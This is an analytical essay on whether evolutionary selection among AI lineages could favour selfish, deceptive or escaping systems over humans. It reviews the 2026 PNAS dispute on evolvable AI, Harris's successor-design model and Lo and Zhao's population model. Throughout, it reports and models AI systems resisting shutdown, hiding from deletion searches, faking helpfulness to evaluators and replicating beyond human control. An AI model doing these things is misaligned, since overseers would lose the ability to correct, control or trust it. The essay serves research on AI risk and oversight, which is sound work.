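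AI could also become the more common form of intelligence without displacing biological life. De Visscher (2020), in *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, estimated how many detectable civilizations of each kind the Milky Way contains, using random values for uncertain quantities such as how often life begins. He counted AI as dominant whenever at least one AI civilization existed, however many biological ones there were, because he assumed that AI would spread faster. By that definition, AI dominated the galaxy in 48% of cases in his main scenario, and biological intelligence in 16%. This result is about which kind is easier to find, so it is not evidence of displacement, and he says explicitly that it does not mean AI suppresses biological intelligence.

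### Whether trade would keep humans alive

Another reply draws on the economic principle of comparative advantage. In 1817 David Ricardo showed that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose a digital mind can produce 60 designs or carry out 20 repairs in a day, while a human can produce one design or carry out two repairs. For each repair, the digital mind gives up three designs, while the human gives up only half a design.

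Suppose they exchange one design for one repair. In the time the human would take to make one design, they can do two repairs and trade them for two designs. The digital mind gives up two designs for those repairs, instead of the six it would give up by doing them itself. Both are better off, so the digital mind has a reason to employ the human even though it is ten times better at repairs.

Comparative advantage is a good answer to anyone who thinks that superior machines would leave humans with nothing to do. But it doesn't answer Moravec's argument that humans would be unable to afford to live, because the gains from trade it guarantees may be too small to buy food.

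The difficulty is worse for digital minds because they can be copied. In Ricardo's example, each country had a fixed number of workers, so the better producer was always short of labour. If repairs pay well, though, people can keep running more copies of a digital mind to do them until the price of a repair falls to roughly what it costs to run a copy for the job, and a human doing the same work cannot charge more than that.

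People also need land to grow food, and the world has about 2,000 square metres of cropland per person. At 10 watts per square metre, solar panels on that land would generate 480 kilowatt-hours a day, worth $48 at ten cents each, before the cost of the panels. If a machine could do a person's daily work with 20 kilowatt-hours, the person could earn about $2 a day, the price of that electricity. They would still be better off working than not working, as Ricardo's theory says, but they couldn't outbid a solar farm's owner for the land that feeds them.

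These numbers describe an extreme future. Farmland does not cost $48 a day per person now, because solar panels on a tiny fraction of it could power all the world's data centres, and most electricity comes from sources other than solar. Land would become that expensive only if demand for electricity grew so much that nearly all suitable land was worth covering with panels. Cheap power from space might prevent this. So might a lasting preference for human teachers, nurses or musicians, because machines could not offer a human's service at a lower price.

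Who owns the land also matters. If the person in the example owned their 2,000 square metres, they could keep growing food there, or rent it to the solar company and buy food from somewhere cheaper. High prices threaten people who have only their labour to sell, but provide income to those who own what the machines want. Moravec's taxes would work similarly, by giving everyone a share of what the machines produce. Both solutions last only as long as somebody can enforce property rights and collect taxes from an economy far more capable than its human members.

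Wild animals and plants are in a weaker position than any human. They own no land and cannot trade, so they get no income from rising land prices. They already depend on people to leave land alone or set it aside for them. If digital minds bid up the price of land, every nature reserve would cost its human owners more to keep.

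## The 2026 dispute over evolvable AI

The competition equations treat AI as a population that reproduces. So far, AI systems have multiplied only because people chose to run more of them, much as ranchers choose how many cattle to keep. Comparisons with rival species would fit better if natural selection replaced human choice, because selection would preserve any trait that helped a system spread, including traits nobody wanted. In 2026 two biologists, an AI researcher and a philosopher argued in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) about how close AI is to that point.

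### Why competition might favour selfish machines

The novelist Samuel Butler raised the idea in 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*, when he predicted that machines would one day rule and that people would be to them what horses and dogs are to us. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks made a more rigorous case in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). The philosophers Boudry and Friederich summarized and disputed his argument in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025).

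Hendrycks argues that natural selection will act on AI systems because they meet Lewontin's conditions. There are many systems, some do better than others, and developers copy features of the successful ones. He predicts that companies and governments will compete by adopting the most effective agents they can find, and that this competition will push people to leave more and more decisions to the agents. He expects these agents to be deceptive and power-seeking, with weak moral constraints.

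Suppose two firms use AI agents to negotiate contracts, and one firm's agent sometimes misleads the other side and wins slightly more business. The second firm has a reason to switch to the same agent, even though neither firm asked for a dishonest one.

In nature, altruism evolves mostly among relatives or between individuals that return each other's favours. Hendrycks doubts that either condition would hold between humans and far more capable AI systems. Software also replicates much faster than any virus, so he expects selection to produce complex adaptations very quickly.

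A better-known argument that AI will seek power does not involve evolution. Almost any goal is easier to achieve for a system that stays switched on and has plenty of resources, so a capable system might try to avoid being switched off and to gain resources, whatever its goal. Boudry and Friederich leave that argument aside, so their reply to Hendrycks doesn't rule out dangerous AI in general.

### Domesticated machines

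Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions. But dog breeding meets them too, and people have bred many dogs to be obedient and gentle. When a dog attacks people, its owners often have it killed or stop it from breeding, so it leaves no more puppies.

Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that selection occurs in both cases, but they say the difference determines which traits are favoured, and that Hendrycks's conclusion holds only for blind selection.

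Boudry and Friederich judge domestication by whether people control reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, since most choose their own mates. AI systems were fully domesticated when the two wrote, because people decided which ones to develop and release. According to Harris, AI systems have since taken on a substantial part of the work of designing their successors, but they remain domesticated as long as people still decide which successors to run.

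A domesticated animal or AI system can still be dangerous if its breeders want it to be. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

Boudry and Friederich also argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. It is less Darwinian when lineages borrow heavily from each other, when new designs completely replace old ones, and when designers can foresee the effects of a change. AI development has all three features. This suggests that the two parts of the conjecture are connected, because the borrowing that keeps lineages from separating also weakens natural selection. Evolution in isolated settlements that borrowed little would be more Darwinian than in today's AI industry, and might be more likely to produce ruthless competitors.

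Hendrycks could reply that firms under competitive pressure would fall behind if they bred AI for docility. Boudry and Friederich point out that aviation and nuclear power both became safer despite competition. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and the security failures behind the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 led to costly settlements that contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. But an airline's customers have a strong reason to insist on safety, because they are on the plane if it crashes. People harmed by a firm's AI agent may not be that firm's customers, in which case they would have to rely on courts and regulators.

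AI also differs from aircraft because it has a much wider range of uses and its makers poorly understand how it works. Boudry and Friederich agree that this makes AI harder to regulate, but they don't accept that it makes selection blind. Farmers bred crops for thousands of years without knowing about genes, and although they sometimes produced poisonous potatoes, their crops did not become selfish.

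Another objection is that an AI system might work out which traits its breeders want and fake them. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would do this to protect itself only if it were already selfish, so deception can't explain how selfishness begins. For natural selection to produce selfishness, systems would also have to become more selfish by small steps over many generations without their designers ever responding effectively.

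Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if AI systems "went feral" and reproduced without supervision. After competing for computing time and money for many generations, these systems would probably resist being switched off and could gravely endanger human societies.

But they doubt that blind selection would last even then, because superintelligent systems would plan their own successors. Natural selection should therefore matter less as intelligence increases. This seems too optimistic for separate lineages, since planning within each lineage doesn't prevent selection between them. The colonists in Hanson's model of the space frontier plan their journeys carefully, and selection still favours those who travel fastest. If some lineages plan for growth and others for something else, the first group will eventually outnumber the second unless somebody coordinates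 them.

### Breeders and ecosystems

The PNAS dispute began on 20 April 2026 with *Evolvable AI*, a paper by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. The paper defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. Such systems must replicate and pass on traits that vary and affect how many copies a system leaves. The paper treats adapters, fine-tunes and merged models as genetic material.

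Müller and colleagues distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises in an open environment that nobody controls. Boudry noted in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that this is close to the distinction between domesticated and feral systems.

The rabies virus manipulates the mammals it infects although it has no intelligence. Evolving AI might therefore become dangerous long before it matched human intelligence, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research.

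They also cite experiments with digital organisms. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* mentions Tierra, a system that the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, in which small programs copied themselves in a computer's memory. Shorter programs soon evolved that had lost their copying instructions and used their neighbours' instead. Some neighbours then evolved resistance to these parasites. Ray had not programmed either outcome.

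Tierra is good evidence that open-ended selection can produce exploitation without anyone intending it. But it provides little evidence of how such selection would begin among language models, because Ray gave his programs the ability to reproduce and built mutation into the system.

Müller and colleagues warn that any imperfect control on reproduction selects most strongly for ways to escape it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a million unauthorized copies of an AI system are running, and one in 10,000 has a trait that helps it hide. A search deletes 99.9% of the ordinary copies but only half of those with the trait. About 1,000 ordinary copies and 50 with the trait survive, so the share with the trait rises from 0.01% to nearly 5%. If the survivors multiply back to a million and face the same search again, about 96% of the copies left will have the trait.

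This works only if the surviving copies rebuild the population themselves. If people delete the copies they can find and then restart the service from an archived original, none of the new copies descend from the hidden ones. People who breed software therefore have a safeguard that doctors fighting bacteria lack, but it fails once copies can multiply elsewhere.

Breeding could also undermine control more directly, because developers select AI systems for intelligence, which makes them better at deceiving people and escaping. Thousands of years of selection have made farm animals easier to manage, since people did not select them for the ability to outwit farmers. Müller and colleagues therefore argue that domestication is a poor guide to AI. Their argument is a serious objection to Boudry and Friederich, although developers can select for honesty at the same time, and a more intelligent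 system is not necessarily more inclined to escape.

The press release contains a stronger claim, that any efficient self-replicating system would sooner or later divert resources vital to human survival, because people and AI systems share resources. That conclusion is too strong, because under the competition equations two populations can share a resource indefinitely if neither takes too much of what the other needs.

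As their main safeguard, Müller and colleagues propose centralized human control over the reproduction of AI systems, which has to be "absolute and complete". This would be a large change from current practice, in which anyone can download an open model such as Qwen. Developers have already made more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen without asking a central authority. People still make each derivative, so this is a breeder scenario, but with thousands of breeders who want different things.

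### How near the danger is

Boudry replied in a PNAS commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*. He agrees that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat but calls the paper's view of how close it is "overstated". He also suggests that deception could come from how developers train AI systems rather than from evolution.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered in *Reply to Boudry*, published on 2 July 2026. They repeat that even human-controlled breeding can go wrong, because people can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, and tests of behaviour may miss rare catastrophic failures. A developer who sees no failures in 10,000 tests can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a system that handles a million tasks a day could fail about 300 times a day. This estimate assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the system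 doesn't behave better when it is being tested.

They reply that the origin of deception matters little. A deceptive system has leverage over people, which could help it gain new abilities, including the ability to reproduce with heritable variation. That would make an ecosystem scenario possible even if the system's deceptiveness had not evolved.

They cite two preprints as evidence that the danger is near. In the first, from 2025, AI systems replicated themselves without explicit prompting. In the second, from 2026, language models broke into other computers and copied themselves there. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities. Copying alone is not enough for natural selection. Most computer viruses replicate but have no source of variation, so Boudry and Friederich count them as only a marginal case. The experiments show that AI systems can copy themselves, which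 evolution in the open would require. To show that such evolution had begun, researchers would need to find copies that changed, passed on the changes and spread at different rates as a result.

Müller and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They conclude that when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. This rule is stronger than the declaration's, which covers only cost-effective measures. Signed copies and careful logging might easily meet that condition, but a ban on publishing open models would be much harder to justify.

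They add that they and Hendrycks reached similar intuitions from different backgrounds. But they draw on Hendrycks's paper for part of their case, so the agreement is not fully independent.

The two sides also disagree about the PNAS paper's comparison with COVID-19, which warned of a "Wuhan moment" for evolvable AI. Müller and colleagues accept that the virus had already evolved in animals before it infected people, whereas AI systems may have taken only the first steps. They say the comparison concerns regulation, because scientists knew the possible routes to a new disease in advance and governments could have restricted them.

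Boudry and his critics therefore largely agree about the most dangerous case. They mainly disagree about how soon AI systems could reproduce in the open with heritable differences, and how much to spend on preventing this before anyone sees it happen.

### Measuring whether a system can become a lineage

It is hard to settle a disagreement about how near evolvable AI is without a way to measure it. Eight days after the reply, Rana and Singh (2026) published *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*. They propose that developers assess "evolvability" separately from a model's general abilities, and they list five properties to look for.

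| Property | What an assessor would look for |
|---|---|
| Replication | The system can create new instances of itself without human involvement |
| Heredity | Prompts, memories, adapters, tools, code or policies persist into later versions |
| Variation | The system or its copies change through rewriting, fine-tuning, merging or making new tools |
| Selection | Rewards, benchmarks, popularity, sales or the ability to evade deletion affect which versions continue |
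| Access | The system can use browsers, command lines, cloud computers, robots or an institution's procedures |

The three Qwen lineages that Gilestro trained and merged for six generations illustrate how the assessment might work. They had heredity because each child continued its parent's adapter, and variation because each learned new skills. Some versions of the experiment also had selection, since a merge was kept only if it beat the unchanged parent. The lineages in those versions would have three of the five properties. But none of the lineages could start new copies or reach outside systems, and stopping the experiment would have ended them.

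Rana and Singh consider the complete system more important than the model inside it. They cite an agent called Continual Harness, which revises its own prompt, skills and memory during a continuous run and can combine this with updates to the model. If two agents built on identical models each passed on their notes, their successors could inherit very different things.

Developers of high-impact agents would have to keep lineage records, including prompts, memories, adapters and merges, and meet explicit conditions before release. An agent could not acquire cloud computers or deploy itself without supervision, and each variant would have a signature that its developer could revoke. Developers would run agents in restricted environments, keep independent logs of risky actions, and test whether the agents still accepted shutdown in unfamiliar conditions.

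An auditor could check compliance with most of these conditions, but that wouldn't show how close a system is to spreading by itself. One possible measure is R, the reproduction number that epidemiologists use for infections. Here, R would be the average number of unauthorized copies that each copy makes before someone deletes it. If R is 0.9, one escaped copy leads to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 copies on average, including itself, and then the chain dies out. If R is 1.1, the chain may grow until it runs out of suitable machines or people find a better way to stop it.

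Even a chain that would normally die out carries some risk, because one of the ten copies might change in a way that raises R above 1. Defenders would therefore want to keep R well below 1. At 0.5, an escape would lead to only two copies on average, so such a change would be less likely.

### When AI systems design their descendants

The dispute rests on the assumption that breeders get what they select for, or at least find out when they don't. Harris tested this assumption with a mathematical model, published in April 2026, of AI systems that design their own successors. It is a breeder scenario in that humans decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive, but the programs, not the humans, choose how those descendants differ from their parents.

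Harris's main result is that a program's long-run success depends on how well its descendants do, and only partly on its own performance. Harris measures this success by the lineage exponent, the average factor by which a lineage multiplies each generation over the long run.

Suppose program A has a fitness of 3, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5. Program B and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. A's lineage leads by 3 to 2 after one generation and by 4.5 to 4 after two. B's lineage leads by 8 to 6.75 after three generations and is almost nine times as large after ten. The humans rewarded only present performance, but the lineage that was better at designing successors still came out ahead.

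Exact copying can raise average fitness in this model to the highest reachable value, but this benefits people only if they reward what is good for them. If the harm a program can do has no limit, the outcome can be catastrophic even at maximum fitness.

Harris also considers a case in which fitness is the sum of real usefulness and a bonus from deceiving the evaluators. Suppose an honest program has a usefulness of 10, while a deceptive one has a usefulness of 8 and gains another 4 by hiding its mistakes, for a total of 12. The deceptive program's lineage then grows 1.2 times as fast as the honest one's. If the two lineages start with equal shares of computing power and pass on their traits unchanged, the deceptive one will have about 97% of it after 20 generations.

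This result weakens the objection that deception presupposes selfishness. In this model, a deceptive program only has to produce answers that evaluators overrate and pass that tendency on, even if it doesn't care about its own survival or intend to mislead anyone. Boudry and Friederich could still reply that designers would notice the tendency and select against it, so the outcome depends on how often evaluators catch it.

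Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective measures, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgement. Objective scoring could remove the reward for flattering the judges, but Müller and colleagues worry about this kind of selection because a system that does better on demanding tasks may also be better at escaping control.

The model does not include communication between AI systems, and its programs can't adapt their designs to the behaviour of people or other systems. Its lineages branch but never exchange anything, as if already isolated. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes what the model omits. According to the PNAS paper, a language model might predict which functions it needs to survive and replicate, then find code for them elsewhere, much as bacteria acquire resistance genes from unrelated bacteria. A trick for fooling evaluators could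 then spread through many lineages at once, but a fix that made systems more honest could spread just as fast.

Humans allocate all the computing power in the model, so the model also can't show what would happen in an ecosystem scenario, where systems obtain their own.

### Humans and AI as one evolving unit

The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey suggests instead that humans and AI might stop being two populations and become parts of one individual, in which case competition would be the wrong model. Something similar happened to the ancestors of every animal and plant when a bacterium began to live inside another microbe. The bacterium's descendants, mitochondria, supply our cells with energy and can no longer reproduce outside them.

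Two partners can become one unit in this sense only if the pair evolves as a whole. Pairs must differ from each other, produce new pairs that resemble them, and vary in how many they produce. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) argues that outside conditions can impose these properties on partners that don't yet have them. Rainey calls such conditions a scaffold.

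He illustrates this with an experiment on bacteria that glowed red or green. His colleagues put equal numbers of both into 60 small wells, so the wells looked yellow. Every 48 hours, they kept 30 of the 60 communities and used samples from each to start two new ones. When they chose the survivors at random, the faster-growing green bacteria had taken over after 35 rounds. When they kept the communities closest to yellow, red and green continued to live together, because selection on whole communities outweighed the advantage of green bacteria within each one.

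Rainey argues that a law could do the same for people and AI. It would require everyone to carry an AI device and to copy its contents to a device for each of their children. Children would then inherit their parents' genes and the AI that had learned from their parents. If some combinations of genes and AI led people to have more children, natural selection would act on those combinations. Rainey expects people and AI to become increasingly dependent on each other, until the pairing would last without the law. He also worries that governments or religious groups might alter what the devices pass on.

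Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, distinguishes this route from two others. In the first, AI persists and changes the conditions in which people live, but the human–AI combination does not reproduce. Today's language models are closest to this case. In the second, AI systems form evolving lineages of their own and then enter lasting partnerships with people. These partnerships might need policing, or a choice of partners, to keep both sides' interests aligned. The first route could not produce a joint individual, but the other two could.

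Current AI systems receive most of their changes from companies, not from a user's parents, which would work against the inherited version. If updates replaced a fifth of a device's inherited contents every year, only about 0.4% would be left after 25 years, too little for selection between families to have much effect. The updates would also keep lineages from separating, since every family would receive the same ones.

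The other is timing. Rainey's colleagues selected among whole communities every two days, but human families reproduce only once every few decades. If AI systems could also copy themselves independently of their users, they might go through thousands of generations between one human generation and the next. Selection among them could then favour systems that spread well but harm their users, as it favoured green bacteria when nobody selected for yellow communities.

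Even if humans and AI united successfully, people might not be in charge. Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, argue that growing interdependence could cause selection to act on humans and AI together. In one future they consider, people provide reproduction and energy while AI handles information, according to a press release from idw, a German science news service. Hochberg says this would not necessarily be threatening. But Rainey's later paper argues that parts of a new individual have always lost some of their independence, and that people could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate, even though they created their partner.

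Businesses might make this transition sooner than families. Companies compete, but they don't normally produce offspring that closely resemble them. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* suggests that they could if AI systems contained a company's routines, training methods and accumulated knowledge. Someone could then copy those systems to a new place and recruit new people to work with them. Market competition between firms would favour the combinations of people and AI that founded the most successful copies. Each firm would tend to hire and keep people who complied with its AI system's decisions, and a person who did not fit in would risk being replaced by another person as well as by a machine.

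## A population model of humans and AI

Samuel Butler predicted in his 1863 letter *Darwin Among the Machines* that machines would one day rule, but he also gave a reason to expect them to be kind. He argued that people on the whole treat their horses and cattle well, and that machines would depend on people as much as people depend on animals. In the text reprinted in *Canterbury Pieces*, he expected machines to need people to feed them, repair them when they are "sick" and produce their young.

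Butler did not find this very reassuring. He expected machines to stop depending entirely on people once they could reproduce by themselves, and he thought people were eager to give them that ability. He ended the letter by calling for the destruction of every machine. In his 1872 novel, *Erewhon*, he attributed the same hope to people who would accept "so dishonourable a future".

His comparison with farm animals also leaves out competition between farmers. People depend on hens for eggs, but a farmer who gives each hen more space has higher costs than other farmers and may have to sell at the same price. Depending on hens therefore does not make it profitable for an individual farmer to treat them kindly.

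In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) use a mathematical model to study when natural selection among AI lineages favours behaviour that benefits people, and whether it favours enough of that behaviour for people to survive.

### The parts of the model

The AI population consists of instances, each a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a standard model. A large system therefore counts as several instances. A lineage is a set of instances that inherit the same pattern of behaviour, such as a model family. An AI generation is one cycle of training and deployment. It takes between three months and a year, so a human generation spans 25 to 120 AI generations.

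In each generation, an instance either puts all its resources into making more instances (self-directed) or spends a fraction c of those resources on a service to people, such as public health (aligned). "Aligned" describes only the instance's behavior, not its goals. Each lineage has an aligned share f, the probability that one of its instances takes the aligned action, and the next generation inherits f.

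Each generation has a probability p of a shock that hits all instances at once, such as a flaw in shared weights, a power failure or a coordinated shutdown. To show how many instances can share one weak point, Lo and Zhao cite OpenAI's report that it ran about 10,000 agents at the same time on a single mathematical problem in September 2026.

After a shock, instances have descendants only through restoration. Each instance can produce h<sub>A</sub> new ones through the lineage's own efforts, and people add h<sub>H</sub> more if they choose to restore it. People restore an aligned instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. The accuracy s is 1 if people help only the systems that helped them, and 1/2 if they make no distinction.

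| Action | Average descendants in a normal generation | Average descendants after a shock |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | m(1 − c) | s h<sub>H</sub> + h<sub>A</sub> |
| Self-directed | m | (1 − s)h<sub>H</sub> + h<sub>A</sub> |

Here m is the number of new instances that a self-directed instance can pay for in a normal generation.

### Why a shared benefit is not enough

Suppose one lineage spends 10% of its resources on public health. Healthier people build 5% more computers, and every lineage gets the same 5% increase. If lineages would otherwise stay the same size, the helpful one is multiplied by 0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945 each generation, while a rival that spends everything on its own growth is multiplied by 1.05. If people instead build 50% more computers, the factors are 1.35 and 1.5. In both cases the helpful lineage's growth factor is nine-tenths of its rival's, so if the two start at equal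 size, it will be about 12% as large as its rival after 20 generations.

Lo and Zhao prove that if people restore and reward all AI systems alike, selection favours zero alignment, however much AI depends on people. The size of the benefit makes no difference because both lineages receive it, while only one bears the burden of producing it.

Helpful behaviour can spread if people reward it directly. Suppose a rewarded instance receives extra resources worth a fraction B of its normal yield, and r = 2s − 1 measures how strongly people favour aligned instances. Selection favours full alignment if rB is at least c. With a cost c of 10% and an accuracy s of 90%, the reward must be at least 12.5% of the normal yield. This condition resembles Hamilton's rule, under which animals evolve to help relatives if the benefit, multiplied by how closely they are related, exceeds the cost.

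Customers already pay for AI systems they find useful, so rewards in normal times may be the most realistic source of alignment today. But customers reward what helps them, which may not help people in general.

### Helpful behaviour as insurance

Selection can favour some alignment even if people give no rewards in normal times, because restoration after a shock acts as insurance. Suppose shocks occur in 2% of generations, alignment reduces reproduction by 10%, people restore only aligned instances, and lineages cannot restore themselves. The table follows five lineages through 49 normal generations and one shock, after which people replace each aligned instance with one new one. Sizes are relative to that of a wholly self-directed lineage after the 49 normal generations.

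| Aligned share | Size after 49 normal generations | Part that survives the shock | Final size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.78 | 5% | 0.039 |
| 0.20 | 0.37 | 20% | 0.074 |
| 0.50 | 0.08 | 50% | 0.040 |
| 1 | 0.006 | 100% | 0.006 |

The self-directed lineage leads until the shock and then disappears. The fully aligned lineage survives, but it gives up so much for protection that it ends up tiny. A share of 0.20 gives the best result.

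This share follows from maximizing average growth over many generations. Growth compounds, so the quantity to maximize is the average logarithm of the growth factor. Leaving out constants, this is

p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − cf).

It is largest when p/f = (1 − p)c/(1 − cf), which simplifies to f = p/c. With p = 0.02 and c = 0.10, f is 0.20.

If people make mistakes and lineages can partly restore themselves, the share that selection favours is

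f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h<sub>A</sub>/h<sub>H</sub>)/r,

or 0 if the result is negative, or 1 if it is above 1. The formula applies when s is above 1/2. The term containing 1 − s is the loss from misdirected help, since self-directed instances sometimes get restored without having paid for it. The term containing h<sub>A</sub>/h<sub>H</sub> is the loss from self-restoration, because a lineage that can recover alone has less need of insurance.

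With perfect targeting, a self-restoration ratio (h<sub>A</sub>/h<sub>H</sub>) of 0.1 lowers the favoured share from 0.20 to about 0.10 (0.20 − 0.98 × 0.1). The share reaches zero at a ratio of about 0.204 (0.20/0.98), so alignment can vanish while people are still nearly five times better than AI at restoring it. The table gives other combinations.

| Targeting accuracy | No self-restoration | Ratio 0.05 | Ratio 0.10 | Ratio 0.15 |
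|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 95% | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| 85% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even lineages that depend entirely on people for restoration need an accuracy above about 85.5% before selection favours any alignment. Without other rewards, the share also can't exceed p/c. If engineers made AI reliable enough that shocks came only once in 1,000 generations, the maximum share would fall from 0.20 to 0.01. Greater reliability is good for users, but in this model it weakens selection for helpful AI lineages.

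### How the incentive disappears

A lineage could put resources into its own recovery instead of serving people. In this example, an aligned instance spends a tenth of its yield on alignment and people give it one unit of restoration in return, so each unit of resources spent on alignment brings ten units of restoration. If a unit spent on backup machines or automatic repair brings more than ten, selection switches abruptly from alignment to self-reliance. The lineage still spends resources on protection, but that spending no longer benefits people.

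Population growth can have the same effect without any new technology. Suppose people can provide one replacement each for a million instances, but must spread this capacity over the whole AI population. Suppose also that 5% of instances can recover unaided. With perfect targeting, selection favours an aligned share of 0.15 when there are a million instances, 0.10 when there are two million, and zero when there are about 4.1 million.

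Whether this loss is permanent depends on how well AI can grow alone. Lo and Zhao show that if a self-directed lineage would grow in the long run without human help, the population eventually becomes so large that alignment never returns. In this example, that happens if the population grows by more than about 6% in a normal generation. If AI cannot keep growing without people, shocks sometimes shrink the population enough to make alignment advantageous again.

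This argument applies best to help in limited supply, such as spare processors or engineers' time. A software patch can repair a billion copies as easily as a thousand, so each copy gets no less help as the population grows. Lo and Zhao treat restoration this way in a later part of the model.

People can also undermine the incentive by leaving others to do the checking. Suppose that after a breakdown, one hospital investigates which AI systems had served patients well and restores only those. That hospital pays for the investigation, but every hospital benefits if AI systems become more helpful. Careful people then face the same problem that kept helpful AI lineages from spreading.

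In the model, people who carefully target their help have fewer descendants because of the effort, and selection eliminates them if everyone shares the benefits equally. If careful people keep enough of the benefit for themselves, care can spread, but only if enough people are careful to begin with. In the example without self-restoration, if careful people never make mistakes and everyone else restores systems at random, more than 71% of people must be careful before selection favours any alignment.

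The weak point of this argument is that careful checking need not be hereditary. People can copy habits from their neighbours, which could make free riding spread much faster than in the model. But they can also fund inspectors through taxes, as they do for food safety.

### Whether the help is enough for people to survive

Selection can favour some alignment but too little to sustain the human population. Lo and Zhao give the human growth rate per generation as

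γ<sub>H</sub> + Λ[fβ<sub>+</sub> − (1 − f)β<sub>−</sub>].

People would grow at the rate γ<sub>H</sub> without AI. Aligned activity raises this rate in proportion to β<sub>+</sub>, and self-directed activity lowers it in proportion to β<sub>−</sub>. The influence of AI, Λ, is zero when there is no AI and rises towards Λ<sub>max</sub> as AI becomes more numerous relative to people. Human growth stays positive at full influence only if the aligned share is above

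f<sub>req</sub> = (β<sub>−</sub> − γ<sub>H</sub>/Λ<sub>max</sub>)/(β<sub>+</sub> + β<sub>−</sub>).

Suppose γ<sub>H</sub> is 0.2, both effects of AI are 0.5 and the greatest influence is 1. The required share is then (0.5 − 0.2)/1, or 0.3. If selection favours a share of 0.10, the human growth rate at full influence is 0.2 + 0.05 − 0.45 = −0.2, so the population falls by about 18% per generation. Natural growth and the tenth of AI activity that helps people are together too small to offset the harm from the rest.

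The decline would be easy to miss at first because, with the same numbers, the human population keeps growing until AI reaches half its greatest influence.

This threshold, f<sub>req</sub>, decides survival only if the AI population can outgrow people without their help and its aligned share is already at the level selection favours. Under these conditions, people die out with probability 1 if the aligned share is below f<sub>req</sub>, and both populations grow without limit if it is above. In this example, with a self-restoration capacity of 0.1 and 50 AI generations to each human one, AI can outgrow people if it grows by more than about 5% in a normal generation.

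The survival threshold is also harder to reach than the threshold for having any alignment. If people needed an aligned share of only 0.10, targeting would have to be more than 91.5% accurate, even if lineages could not restore themselves. With perfect targeting, the self-restoration ratio would have to stay below 0.102, half the level at which alignment disappears.

The two populations can also reinforce each other's growth or decline. If a larger human population can offer more restoration, human growth makes alignment more valuable, and more alignment helps the human population grow. In one simulation, five shocks in the first human generation held AI back long enough for the human population to reach the safe side of the threshold. In another simulation with the same starting point but only one shock, AI grew faster and the human population declined towards zero. The human population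 reached the threshold within ten human generations in 52% of 1,000 such runs. That percentage depends on the parameters chosen, but the two simulations show that a few chance shocks early on can determine whether the same populations end up coexisting.

### When AI cannot restore itself

By contrast, Lo and Zhao prove that the human population does not shrink towards zero if AI lineages cannot restore themselves, human help for AI disappears as people do, and the influence of AI has an upper limit. As people become scarce, each shock destroys more of the AI population. AI then has less effect on people, whose numbers can recover.

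In a simulation of this case, selection favoured an aligned share of 0.20, but people needed 0.32. AI grew and people declined until too few people remained to repair the AI. The AI population then collapsed, people recovered, and AI began to grow again. Forgan's predatory probes and their prey went through similar cycles.

Butler was therefore partly right about dependence. In the model, machines' dependence on people protects people from extinction even when the machines are not kind enough to let them prosper. But this protection is weaker than it sounds, because the equations allow fractions of a person. A real population that fell to a few hundred might die out by bad luck before the machines that depended on it broke down.

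### While people control what is copied

In a breeder scenario, people can penalize unhelpful systems by giving them less computing power, without waiting for a shock to favour the helpful ones. Lo and Zhao compare four kinds of AI under such a penalty. One stays self-directed, another really helps people, a third spends resources on looking helpful, and a fourth spends resources on replicating where nobody controls it.

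In the model's example, real help uses 10% of a system's resources, a convincing disguise uses 15% and escape uses 20%. Evaluators misjudge one system in ten. If the penalty for a bad evaluation is below about 12% of a system's descendants, selfish systems do best. If it is above about 56%, disguised systems do best, because honest systems lose many descendants to mistaken penalties and disguised ones lose none. Real help does best only when the penalty is between these limits.

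This range exists only because the example assumes that faking the service puts a system at a greater disadvantage than providing it. If the disadvantage of faking were 5%, no penalty would make honest systems win. Harris's model also favours deception when it benefits the deceiver.

People also have to remain able to judge AI without relying on it. If maintaining this ability lowers people's reproduction by 30%, and a failure of AI ruins those who lack the ability in 6% of human generations, selection favours independence in only a fifth of cases. If the strength of human control depends on that share, a maximum penalty of 50% shrinks to 10%. Reliable AI would therefore weaken both human control and the incentive to prepare for failures.

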